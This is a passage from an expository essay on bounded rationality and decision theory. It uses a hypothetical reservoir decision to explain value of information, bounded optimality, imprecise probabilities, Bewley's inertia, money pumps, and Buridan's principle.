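| Balance if it builds at once (million dollars) | +30.5 | −28 | +1.25 |
| Balance if it learns the risk first (million dollars) | +30.5 | 0 | +15.25 |

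An agent that learns the risk first will build only the safer dam, so the study is worth up to 15.25 − 1.25 = 14 million dollars. On average, the study prevents three deaths, worth 39 million, but half the time the agent gives up a 50 million dollar gain, for an average loss of 25 million.

A study that costs 200,000 dollars would be well worth buying. If the only available study cost 20 million, the agent would do better to build the dam at once, despite a 50 percent chance that it would have rejected the dam with better information. The cost of calculating can therefore be a reason to act in ignorance, but the argument for safety depends on the opposite.

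Real studies also make mistakes. If this one identifies the correct risk 90 percent of the time, it is worth about 11.1 million dollars. If it is right less than about 52 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the agent should build regardless of the result. Even a perfect study is worthless if it can't change the choice. If the two possible risks were 0.5 and 1.2 percent, for example, the balance would be positive at either risk, so the agent could skip the study.

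Delay can also be harmful. Horvitz imagines a computer advising on an intensive-care patient who is struggling to breathe. The best treatment depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition, and the computer's estimate of that probability becomes more precise the longer it calculates. But a more precise estimate is less useful if the patient has deteriorated in the meantime.

Horvitz illustrates this with curves and gives no patient data, but some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a stored rule gives immediate advice worth 40 points, and each minute of delay removes a fixed percentage of the value of any advice:

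| Minutes of computing | Value without delay costs | Value if each minute removes 10% | Value if each minute removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stored rule) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 65 | 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 59 | 6 |

The computer should stop calculating after two minutes if the deterioration is slower, and use the stored rule immediately if it is faster. In Horvitz's own example, the computer also switches between two methods of calculation, because one improves faster at first and the other becomes more precise in the end.

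He contrasts this approach with the usual study of how long algorithms take to finish, which treats an unfinished result as worthless. Many unfinished results are useful, such as a rough estimate that already puts the dam's chance of failure below the break-even point.

### Deciding how to decide

The agent had to calculate to learn that the study was worth up to 14 million dollars. It could have first asked whether that calculation was worth the effort, and before that, whether that question was worth asking. The title of economist Barton Lipman's paper on limited rationality, *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, describes this problem well.

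Horvitz warns that an agent may face an "infinite analytical regress" unless something limits how much it reasons about its own reasoning. He would like a sound theory of where to set the limit, but he expects designers will often have to rely on experience or assumptions.

The levels don't necessarily get easier, either. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best calculation is often harder than the original problem. The reservoir decision has only two options, to build or not, but an agent that can investigate ten factors in any order and stop after any of them has 9,864,100 possible investigations to choose from. To find the best one, it would also have to predict what each might reveal.

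The regress would prevent an agent from acting only if the agent had to settle every higher question before starting on a lower one. Working programs don't do this, because at some level each follows a fixed procedure that it has not chosen, as Dennett's first robot did when it pulled the wagon out of the room. The regress makes it hard to show that the agent has done the best possible amount of thinking, but the agent can act without showing that.

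A rough estimate is often enough to decide whether further analysis is worthwhile. An agent that knows a $200,000 study is worth between $5 million and $14 million doesn't need to refine that estimate before ordering the study. The decision is harder when the study costs about as much as it is worth, but then the wrong choice loses little on average.

### Choosing a program instead of a calculation

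Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking a different question. They don't ask which action is best, or which calculation the agent should do before acting. They ask which program would perform best on the agent's machine, including the effects of the time it spends computing. A program with this property is bounded-optimal:

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L<sub>M</sub>

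Here M is the machine and L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the average value of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments, weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" means the program with the highest average.

Chess shows how this differs from ordinary decision theory. A program that searched every possible continuation would choose the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, so it would lose on time in every serious game. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest average score under tournament rules, including the time limit. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs can't play legal chess, but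 because their number is finite, at least one must have the highest average score.

Any such machine therefore has a best program, provided that every program's results have a definite value. This makes limited computing power a weaker reason to conclude that there is no answer, since the best program is defined partly by those limits. But nobody knows which program is best.

The agent no longer has to choose how to decide, because its program already determines how long it calculates. The designer has to make that choice instead by finding a good program, and the designer's time and computing power are also limited.

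Sometimes the designer's task is easy. Suppose an agent can use one of several methods and every month of delay costs the same amount. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program in their simple model runs the single method with the highest expected result after subtracting the cost of time. For the reservoir, suppose a one-month desk study identifies the risk correctly 70 percent of the time and a six-month survey does so 90 percent of the time. The table ignores their fees:

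| Method | Expected balance before delay costs (million dollars) | If each month costs 1 million | If each month costs 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Desk study | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Survey | 12.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

The survey is best in one case and the desk study in the other.

When the deadline is uncertain, the best program may run a quick method first and a slower one afterwards, so that it has an early answer to fall back on. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters. If the machine hasn't finished with a letter when the next one arrives, it uses its best answer so far or sends the unfinished letter to a reject bin. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of methods performed about 7 percent better than the best single method, with no extra computing power.

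They also show that an agent can do well without knowing what kind of time pressure it will face. The agent runs the best program for a one-day deadline, then the best for two days, four days, eight days and so on. Suppose a minister demands an answer after seven days. If the agent runs on a machine four times as fast as the original, it can do 28 days of the original machine's work by then. The first four programs need only 15, so the agent already has the eight-day program's answer, which is at least as good as any the original machine could have produced in seven days.

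This program still needs a stopping rule in case nobody interrupts it. When delay makes the result less valuable, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, so their design, which is backed by a proof, includes Simon's rule. The designer has to supply a suitable level, which depends on how much value is lost with delay.

In other cases the designer's task is much harder. Russell and Subramanian report a result by John Binder about choosing the best sequence of methods for an uncertain deadline. If the designer can learn about the deadline only by asking for its probability at individual times, the number of questions can grow exponentially in the worst case. Russell and Subramanian also expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve with more complicated programs.

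The designer can spread the cost of designing a program over many decisions. Spending 5 million dollars to improve each of 1,000 dam decisions by 20,000 dollars yields 20 million dollars, but spending that much on one dam would yield only 20,000. Bounded optimality doesn't help with a single known dam, because the best program is the one that immediately prints the right answer, and the designer can't write it without working out the answer first.

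The designer therefore has to choose a class of environments, such as all dams or all projects that might kill people, and decide how likely each environment is. A program that performs best on average across ordinary dams may do badly on an unusual one.

### Looking further or looking wider

Designing a program includes deciding how to divide its effort. The agent could consider more of the people the dam affects, or follow the effects on fewer people further into the future. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models this choice mathematically.

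The model represents the world as a network. Each node is a person or other being whose welfare matters, and each link joins two beings that directly affect each other. Breadth is the total number of nodes and links the agent represents. The agent can reduce breadth by treating a village as one node. Depth is the number of steps into the future the agent considers.

If U(t) is the total welfare at step t, the true value of a plan is

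M* = U(0) + γU(1) + γ²U(2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The agent adds up only the steps within its depth. Its regret is the M* of the best possible plan minus the M* of the plan it chooses. A better strategy is one that has less regret on average for the same amount of computing.

To show how breadth limits depth, Kanwal and colleagues assume that a picture with breadth b and depth H requires αb + βbH<sup>p</sup> units of resources, where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term covers storing the picture, and the second covers following it forward. When the second term dominates, an agent that doubles its breadth with the same resources loses about half its depth if p is 1 and about 29 percent if p is 2.

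This formula leaves out the computation needed to compare plans, which the paper acknowledges can grow exponentially. The smooth trade-off describes problems in which the agent can avoid most of that computation.

The paper's example is a website that wants to reduce hostility among five users: two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" who links the two sides. The website can punish some of them at the start. Punishment reduces hostility immediately but causes resentment, which spreads through the network. The totals below are negative because they measure harm, so higher is better:

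| Users punished | First two steps | First ten steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.765 | −1.304 | −1.348 |
| The extremists | −0.297 | −0.581 | −0.634 |
| The extremists and the connector | −0.088 | −0.715 | −0.955 |

An agent that looks only two steps ahead punishes the connector too, because this quickly cuts the extremists off from the moderates. It misses the resentment that later spreads through all the connector's links, and its regret is about 0.32. An agent that looks ten steps ahead makes the best choice of the three.

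Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the agent treats the extremists and the connector as a single node, it has to punish all three or none, and its regret is about 0.32 however far ahead it looks. Three nodes would be enough, as long as the connector has its own.

For the reservoir, this means the agent needs a list with the details that separate a good option from a bad one. Adding more detail doesn't always make the list better. If the dam threatens only the hamlet at the bottom of the valley, an agent that treats the whole valley as one place could miss the option of moving the hamlet. Recording each resident's occupation would probably make no difference.

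Kanwal and colleagues suggest that agents with the same values can disagree because they divide their effort differently. They describe utilitarianism as considering many people in moderate depth, and contractualism, which judges acts by whether each person could reasonably object, as considering fewer people in more depth. They call these descriptions caricatures. In their model, strict moral rules save effort by ruling out plans, but as the agent considers more people and longer periods, more plans break a rule, and eventually all of them may.

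In the model, the agent knows exactly how the world works and what everyone's welfare is worth, so regret comes only from simplifying the problem. The model therefore leaves out the main uncertainty about the reservoir, its chance of failure. Measuring regret also requires finding the ideal choice, which is possible for a network of five users but not for the whole future of a valley. A designer can use regret to compare strategies on small test problems, but the agent can't use it to decide when to stop calculating on a large one.

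The discount factor also strongly affects how much an agent ignores by stopping early. The model allows any value between 0 and 1, and the example uses 0.9. At 0.97 per step, an agent that stops calculating at step 100 ignores about 5 percent of the total weight, which is little by the model's own standard. At 0.999, it ignores about 90 percent.

Because discounting shrinks distant deaths, an agent could have no regret at all and still leave its descendants a dam that will kill them.

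### When every plan has a better one

Kanwal and colleagues measure an agent against the best possible plan. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that there is usually no best possible plan outside small, artificial problems.

He imagines an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is slightly better. But delivering it to the second office and then recharging the battery is better still, because recharging is useful in itself. Delivering it to the first office and then recharging is better than that, and so on. Whatever plan the robot considers, it can usually find a better competing one by adding another useful task.

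If an agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it might never adopt one. This is very close to the argument that a bounded agent will not act. But Pollock calls the result "absurd" and concludes that the standard is wrong, not that agents should do nothing.

One reply is to compare only complete plans for the rest of the agent's existence, since nothing can be added to them. Pollock answers that no agent could construct such a plan. For an agent that tracked only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world, a complete plan would have to cover 2<sup>300</sup> situations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>.

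But an agent can choose well without considering all those situations. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs 2 dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. If the arm succeeds, the agent earns 100 dollars. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 turns, and between turns it can pay a dollar to see which blocks remain.

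There are 2<sup>600</sup> combinations of which blocks are on the table and which are greasy. Yet Pollock found that people quickly saw the best plan, to push each button once and never look. A first push earns 53 dollars on average after its cost. A second push on a block that stayed put earns only 8 dollars, because that block must be greasy. None of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed could solve the problem.

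Pollock's own proposal is to improve plans bit by bit. The agent combines everything it currently intends to do into a master plan, M. It should make a change C if the expected value of the plan with the change is higher than the expected value of the plan without it:

EV(M with C) > EV(M)

An agent that starts with no plans can adopt the first one that is better than doing nothing, but it must be ready to replace that plan with a better one. Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing, in which an agent stays with an acceptable option once it has found one. His agent never finishes reasoning, so when it has to act, it acts on the best plan it has found so far.

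The rule works only if most plans don't interfere with each other and the agent can detect the ones that do. Otherwise, the agent would have to reconsider all its plans before making even a minor decision.

The ability to change plans is also much less useful when an action is irreversible. Suppose the agent first thinks of building the reservoir at once, for an expected balance of +1.25 million dollars. It adopts this plan because it is better than doing nothing. If it later thinks of studying the site first, it will switch, because the study raises the expected balance to about 15 million. But if it only thinks of the study after the dam is full, it can no longer switch.

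An agent can use Pollock's rule to pick the best plan it has found so far, but not to decide whether to act now or keep thinking when nothing forces it to act. It could base that decision on the value of computation. An agent that expects a few more days of thought to produce a much better plan should wait, especially if it can't undo the current one.

### Losses too rare to learn from

Estimating the value of more thought is hardest when the possible loss is rare and very large. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rock under the reservoir has a hidden flaw. If it does, building the dam will kill 100,000 people. At 13 million dollars a death, the loss would be 1.3 trillion dollars, so the chance of a flaw takes 1.3 billion dollars off the expected balance. The agent should not build without a study.

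A study has to be very reliable to change that. Suppose it finds that the ordinary risk of failure is 0.5 percent and reports no flaw. The dam would be worth 30.5 million dollars if we could be certain there was no flaw. But if the study misses one flaw in ten, the remaining danger costs 130 million. Building is worthwhile only if the study misses fewer than about one flaw in 43.

It would be hard to show that the study is so reliable. To be reasonably confident that it misses fewer than one flaw in 43, testers would need it to detect the flaws at around 127 flawed sites without a miss, because a study that missed one in 43 would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing that. If one site in a thousand is flawed, they would have to check roughly 127,000 sites to find that many. They might be able to test the study's equipment on artificial flaws, but then they would have to show that real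 flaws are similar.

An agent that ignores the flaw will probably have an excellent record. If it has built 200 dams, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the sites was flawed. In that case, its designer would see no failures and would see that it decides faster than more careful agents.

Russell and Subramanian's proofs don't cover this kind of case. They divide the agent's life into separate episodes, like letters passing through a sorting machine. After each action the world resets, and the next episode comes from the same probability distribution as the last. Unlike a misdirected letter, a disaster that kills 100,000 people changes every later decision in the valley, and the agent can't use what it learns to do better by those same people.

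The definition of bounded optimality covers more cases than the proofs do. It assigns value to whole histories, so it can account for permanent losses if the designer gives them the right values and probabilities. But the designer has to get those probabilities from somewhere other than the agent's record. Russell and Subramanian call the requirement of an unchanging environment too restrictive. They also leave out deadlines that arrive without warning, where they describe the agent as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff".

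Rare losses also create a problem for one definition in *Bounded Morality*, which calls a strategy efficient if no rival does at least as well in "nearly all likely world states" and better in some. Suppose a strategy skips an inspection and saves 100,000 dollars in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the other case a dam fails and kills 300 people. On a literal reading, the strategy that includes the inspection is not efficient, because skipping it does better in nearly every case. The paper's measure of progress, average regret, avoids this result because the failure, averaged over all 1,000 cases, counts as a loss of 3.9 million dollars per case, far more than the savings.

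### Whether a simple rule can be justified

An agent that can't estimate rare or distant effects could use a simple rule, such as ignoring anything more than a century away. Horvitz calls a method a heuristic if its performance is uncertain or poorly understood, and an approximation once someone proves a limit on its error.

Under the century rule, later effects can sometimes be shown to be smaller than the calculated balance. In the reservoir case, a yearly limit and a discount rate together kept them below the balance of +11 million dollars.

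*Heuristics for Clueless Agents*, by Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, addresses a harder problem. An agent with no adequate grounds for judging which option has better consequences may seem to have no grounds for trusting a rule that picks one.

The rule could be defended by how well it works as a way of making decisions, rather than by whether each choice is correct, which is how Russell and Subramanian judge programs. But their comparison requires a value for what each program brings about. Suppose one program builds every dam like the reservoir and another builds none. If cheap power might draw people onto the flood plain or pay for a hospital, so that each dam's balance could be anywhere from −29 to +51 million dollars, the agent is as uncertain about the programs as it was about the dam.

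Comparing programs can still show that some calculations are a waste. Suppose a third program spends ten years and 2 million dollars investigating each dam's distant effects and ends up with the same range of −29 to +51 million. A program that skipped the investigation and made the same choice would save that time and money. The agent has a good reason to stop calculating, but still no reason to prefer building the dam to leaving the valley alone.

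## Choosing between options that cannot be ranked

If an agent considers failure risks of 0.5 percent and 2 percent equally likely, it can average the reservoir's two balances, +$30.5 million and −$28 million, to get +$1.25 million. But that average depends on the equal weights, and if nobody has built on this kind of rock before, the agent may have no more reason to choose 50–50 than 60–40 or 90–10. It then has only a range, from −$28 million to +$30.5 million, and cannot rank the two options.

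Philosophers and statisticians represent such an agent's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Here, each opinion is a failure risk between 0.5 and 2 percent. Members who put the risk below about 1.28 percent think the agent should build, and those who put it higher think it shouldn't.

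Supporters of this model would use it even if computers were faster. The philosopher Adam Elga rejects their view in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and a faster computer wouldn't supply any, so "54 percent" seems far too exact an answer.

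More evidence can narrow the range, but only if the agent starts with some opinion. Suppose a study that is right 90 percent of the time reports the lower risk for the reservoir. If the agent's weight on the higher risk was anywhere between 10 and 90 percent, it falls to between about 1 and 50 percent. The balance is then at least +1.25 million for every probability in that range, so the agent should build. But if the weight could be anything from 0 to 100 percent before the report, the report does not narrow the range. The statistician Peter Walley, whom the encyclopedia quotes, accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance. He added that people who start with only slightly more definite opinions can reach reasonable conclusions.

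### Rules for a set of probabilities

An agent with a set of probabilities can't just maximize expected value, because each probability gives a different expected value. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast three replacement rules: maximality, E-admissibility and maximin expected value. All three forbid an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. For example, if the reservoir's risk lay between 0.5 and 1.2 percent, its balance would be at least +3.2 million and the agent would have to build it. The rules differ when the better option depends on which probability is used, as it does if the risk could be as high as 2 percent.

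Maximality forbids an option only if some other option is better under every probability the agent considers plausible. Building is better than not building if the risk is 0.5 percent and worse if it is 2 percent, so an agent who considers both figures plausible may do either.

E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, also requires an option to be the best on at least one probability in the set. With only two options, this changes nothing here. But suppose the agent could also build a smaller dam with the same chance of failure, which would gain 9 million dollars and kill 60 people if it failed. Its balance runs from +5.1 to −6.6 million dollars. The small dam is better than building nothing if the risk is 0.5 percent, and better than the large dam if the risk is 2 percent, so maximality permits it. E-admissibility rules it out, even though it looks like a sensible compromise,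 because the large dam is best at every risk below 1.28 percent and building nothing is best at every risk above that.

Under maximin expected value, the agent ranks each option by its lowest expected value in the set. The lowest value is −28 million for building and zero for not building, so the agent does not build. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which assumptions about an agent's preferences lead to this rule, including an aversion to uncertainty.

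Many people seem to have that aversion. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both choices, since one implies that red is more likely than blue and the other implies the reverse. A maximin agent makes both. The chance of red is one third and the chance of blue could be zero, while the chance of "blue or yellow" is two thirds and the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third. (Some experimenters find the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.)

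But maximin depends only on the worst probability. If the reservoir's risk could be anything from zero to 1.3 percent, its balance would range from +50 million to −0.7 million. The agent would give up the chance of a large gain to avoid a small expected loss.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, also discusses the opposite rule, maximax, which ranks options by their highest expected value and therefore favours building. The agent could instead use the middle of the range, a risk of 1.25 percent, which gives a balance of +1.25 million and also favours building. Elga objects that this midpoint rule defeats the purpose of having a set of probabilities. If the evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability, it is strange to think it justifies an exact price for a bet.

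### A reservoir that already stands

Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) proposes a rule that depends on where the agent starts. The theory is named after Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley's agent prefers one option to another only if that option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumes what he calls inertia: the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. Building is not better under every probability, so the agent leaves the valley alone.

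Now suppose somebody built the reservoir years ago. Closing it would forfeit the same gain of 50 million dollars, and the chance that it will fail and kill 300 people is again between 0.5 and 2 percent. Compared with keeping it, closing it has a balance between −30.5 and +28 million dollars. Closing is not better at every probability in that range either, so the agent keeps the reservoir running and leaves the people downstream facing the same risk that it declined to create in the other valley.

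| Rule | New reservoir | Standing reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either choice | Either choice |
| Maximin expected value | Don't build | Close it |
| Maximax expected value | Build | Keep it |
| Midpoint | Build | Keep it |
| Bewley's inertia | Don't build | Keep it |

Maximin gives consistent results here only if the agent compares each option's total value. If an analyst counted keeping the reservoir running as zero and closing it as a change of between −30.5 and +28 million, a maximin agent would keep it running too.

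Like Bewley's rule, any rule that favours the status quo between unranked options keeps the agent with whichever option it started with, so the rule's safety depends on the starting point. If a thousand valleys already contain reservoirs like this one, the agent leaves all the reservoirs in place, with between 1,500 and 6,000 expected deaths, whereas if the valleys are empty, it builds none.

The status quo can also be a plan to act. In Bewley's strictest version of inertia, it is whatever the agent was already planning to do when a surprise occurs. Suppose the agent plans to build a dam because it is sure the risk is 0.5 percent, then finds in a drill core a kind of rock it had thought impossible there. The risk could now be as high as 2 percent. Dropping the plan is not better at every probability in the new range, so the agent still builds the dam.

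Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality, and says it would be equally rational to choose an option that can't be ranked against the status quo. He likes inertia partly because it might explain economic behaviour, such as people's reluctance to buy or sell insurance when the chance of a loss is vague. It also saves effort, since an agent that rarely changes its plans has less to reconsider. He writes that powerful computers wouldn't make a complete lifetime plan possible, because "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity".

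But failing to plan can lead to worse choices. In one of Bewley's examples, a person borrows money without considering the small chance that someone will later offer insurance against a low income. When the offer comes, buying the insurance is not better on every probability, so inertia leads the borrower to refuse it. A plan to borrow slightly more at the start and buy a little insurance if it was offered would have been better on every probability, however unlikely the offer was.

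In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) suggest another reason to keep a default, which is that someone may have had good grounds for choosing it. An employee who knows little about pensions might sensibly accept the contribution already printed on the form, assuming that the administrators chose what suits most people. Likewise, a standing reservoir may have passed a careful inspection that the agent knows nothing about. That possibility is a reason to lower the estimate of its risk, which could make keeping it better under every probability the agent considers. This reasoning doesn't apply if nobody ever inspected the reservoir.

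### Permitted choices that add up to a loss

Without inertia, a series of permitted choices can leave an agent worse off for certain. Suppose the agent plans to build the reservoir, and someone offers it an empty valley in exchange for the plan. Maximality permits the exchange. The person then offers an identical reservoir, except that it gains 49 million dollars instead of 50 million. The new reservoir's balance runs from −29 to +29.5 million, so maximality permits that exchange too. If the agent accepts both offers, it has its original reservoir minus a million dollars, and it could lose another million this way 29 more times before maximality forbade the next reservoir.

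Decision theorists call this a money pump. Bewley points out that inertia prevents it, because the agent would refuse the first exchange. An agent that knows which offers are coming can also avoid it by choosing a plan for the whole series. Any plan that ends with the 49 million dollar reservoir is worse than keeping the original, whatever the probability.

Elga's argument against sets of probabilities uses a different series, in which the agent misses a certain gain. Someone offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and the agent knows that both are coming:

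- Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees 5 dollars whether or not it rains. But if the agent's probability of rain ranges from 10 to 80 percent, the expected value of Bet A alone ranges from −5 to +12.50 dollars, and that of Bet B alone from −7.50 to +10. Maximality permits the agent to refuse each bet, so it may refuse both and get nothing. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, and concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities.

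One reply is that an agent refusing Bet A should plan to accept Bet B. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused Bet A or has never heard of it, so he sees no reason why she must accept Bet B in one case and not the other. He also rejects the idea that refusing Bet A should change her opinion about the weather. On that view, people who decide to wear a rain poncho should become more confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about rain.

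Elga later found that he was wrong about maximin. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he explains that a maximin agent can look ahead. If it accepts Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, because the pair guarantees 5 dollars. Refusing Bet A would lead it to refuse Bet B as well and gain nothing, so it accepts both.

Others deny that refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they add that a similar argument would show there are no incommensurable goods, which seems to prove too much. Elga admits he has no further argument to offer someone who finds refusing both bets acceptable. The dispute matters to people who worry about unknown consequences. The forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*,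 which links to Elga's paper, cites exact probabilities as a reason not to be concerned by the argument from unawareness.

Missing a guaranteed 5 dollars does seem to be a mistake when the agent can see both offers in advance. But the agent can avoid the mistake and keep its set of probabilities by comparing complete plans, since refusing both offers is worse than accepting both on every probability in the set. The agent may still have Sally's problem of having to follow its plan without any new reason to do so, but that is a much smaller fault than being open to a money pump.

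### Paying not to know

Free information can also be harmful. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, an agent with exact probabilities never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that this doesn't hold for sets of probabilities under the plausible existing decision rules.

Suppose a fair lottery decides whether a firm called Red or a firm called Blue builds the reservoir's dam. One firm's dams have a 0.5 percent risk of failure and the other's have a 2 percent risk, but the agent has no idea which firm is which. Because the lottery is fair, the better firm has a one in two chance of winning, whichever it is. The balance is therefore +1.25 million dollars on every probability in the set, and the agent should build.

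A clerk then offers to tell the agent for free which firm won. If the clerk names Red, the chance that the better firm won could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, since the agent knows nothing about Red. The balance again ranges from −28 to +30.5 million. The same happens if the clerk names Blue. A maximin agent would therefore cancel the dam in either case and get nothing. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 1.25 million dollars not to hear the name.

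Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation. The winner's name alone doesn't help the agent, but refusing to hear it is a bad habit when deciding about people's lives, because the agent then can't look up how the winner's earlier dams have held. Maximality permits the agent to listen to the clerk and then build anyway, but it also permits the agent to avoid the clerk. Bradley and Steele prefer rules that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require the agent to avoid it. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, argues that rational agents with sets of probabilities still respect evidence in another sense, because they defer to the opinions they would have if they were better informed.

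### When the reasons run out

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis, because an agent facing options it can't compare has no way to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this misses the point of the model, which some philosophers adopted partly to represent such options. If the agent's evidence and values favour neither building nor leaving the valley alone, a theory that picked one would imply a reason that doesn't exist. Bewley similarly thinks that a rational person does their best to further their interests, and that an erratic choice is not irrational where those interests don't settle the matter.

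This is a good defence of maximality as an account of what the agent has reason to do, but it is less useful to the people downstream, who want to know what the agent will do. To act, a program also needs a procedure for picking between permitted options. Maximality allows it to toss a coin or take the first option on its list. If "build" is first on the list, the program builds every time. If it tosses a coin for each of 1,000 such valleys, it builds about 500 dams, with between 750 and 3,000 expected deaths.

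### Buridan's ass

The traditional example of an agent that can't act is Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. The ass stands halfway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. But having no best option doesn't force it to starve. It could go left by habit or pick a bale at random, and either bale is much better than no hay.

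In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) concluded from the story of Buridan's ass that if a choice between separate options depends on an input that can vary continuously, such as a distance or a time, nothing can guarantee that the agent will make it within any fixed time. A commenter on the forum post *Buridan's ass and the psychological origins of objective probability* rightly distinguishes this from the problem of breaking a tie.

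Lamport's proof puts one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. The ass starts at x, somewhere on the line between them, and A<sub>t</sub>(x) is its position after t seconds. An ass that starts at 0 stays there, so A<sub>t</sub>(0) = 0, and likewise A<sub>t</sub>(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical processes are continuous, so A<sub>t</sub>(x) can't jump as x changes smoothly. As x moves from 0 to 1, A<sub>t</sub>(x) must therefore pass through every value in between. So for any t, including one long enough for the ass to starve, there is a range of starting points from which it has reached neither bale after t seconds.

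The same reasoning applies to an automatic floodgate that should be fully open within a minute if the water is above a certain mark, and fully shut if it is below. At some water levels very close to the mark, the gate will still be only partly open after a minute. The number of factors makes no difference, since this decision depends only on the water level.

Lamport argues that adding a default, such as "if undecided, open the gate", doesn't help because the mechanism must then decide whether it is undecided, which is another choice based on a continuous input. The same problem affects a timer that makes Passamonti's drone turn back after two seconds. If the timer runs on its own clock, an answer could arrive at almost exactly the moment time runs out, and a circuit would have to settle which came first. Random noise doesn't remove the problem either, because although it would shake a ball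 off a knife edge, it is just as likely to push a falling ball back towards the edge.

Indecision between options that cannot be ranked can be dangerous. Lamport describes a driver at a railway crossing who has just enough time to cross before the train. The driver starts, hesitates, and is still on the track when the train arrives, although either crossing or waiting would have been safe. More time helps if the agent can wait safely. A driver who can't decide whether to pass a tree on the left or the right can stop in front of it, so the indecision causes only a delay.

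Computer engineers met the problem in the arbiter, a device that chooses between separate options based on a continuous input. Computers commonly use arbiters to detect whether a keyboard or other device has signalled for attention. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", a computer that checks while the signal is changing may find 2.5 volts. Some circuits may then treat the signal as a yes and others as a no, with unpredictable results. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason.

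The solution is to give the arbiter a little more time. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time. Suppose the chance starts at one in a thousand and falls tenfold with each extra nanosecond. After 15 more nanoseconds, it is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so a computer that made a billion such decisions a second would fail about once in 32 years. Engineers can make this failure less likely than other faults, but on Lamport's assumptions they can't rule it out.

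Those assumptions are open to question. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* points out that anyone using this kind of argument must first prove that the device is continuous. It also notes that some reasonable mathematical models that mix continuous and discrete quantities allow reliable arbiters. Lamport accepts that no experiment could show that a decision takes unlimited time. He treats the principle as a warning that some decisions will occasionally take much longer than expected.

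Most computer operations avoid this problem because stored numbers don't vary continuously. Each stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read it while it is changing. A program that has stored the reservoir's lowest balance, −28 million dollars, can compare it with zero in a fixed number of steps. A floodgate controller still faces the problem because it has to read the level of the rising water, which varies continuously.

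## Whether doing nothing is safe

An agent that never finishes its calculation leaves the valley without a dam, which may also lead to deaths, and most of the estimates so far have counted those deaths as zero. Suppose the valley has a 1 in 50 chance of a severe drought over the 50 years the dam would have stood, and that the drought would kill 100 people without a reservoir and none with one. Not building the dam then leads to 2 expected deaths. Building it leads to 1.5 if its risk of failure is 0.5 percent, and 6 if the risk is 2 percent.

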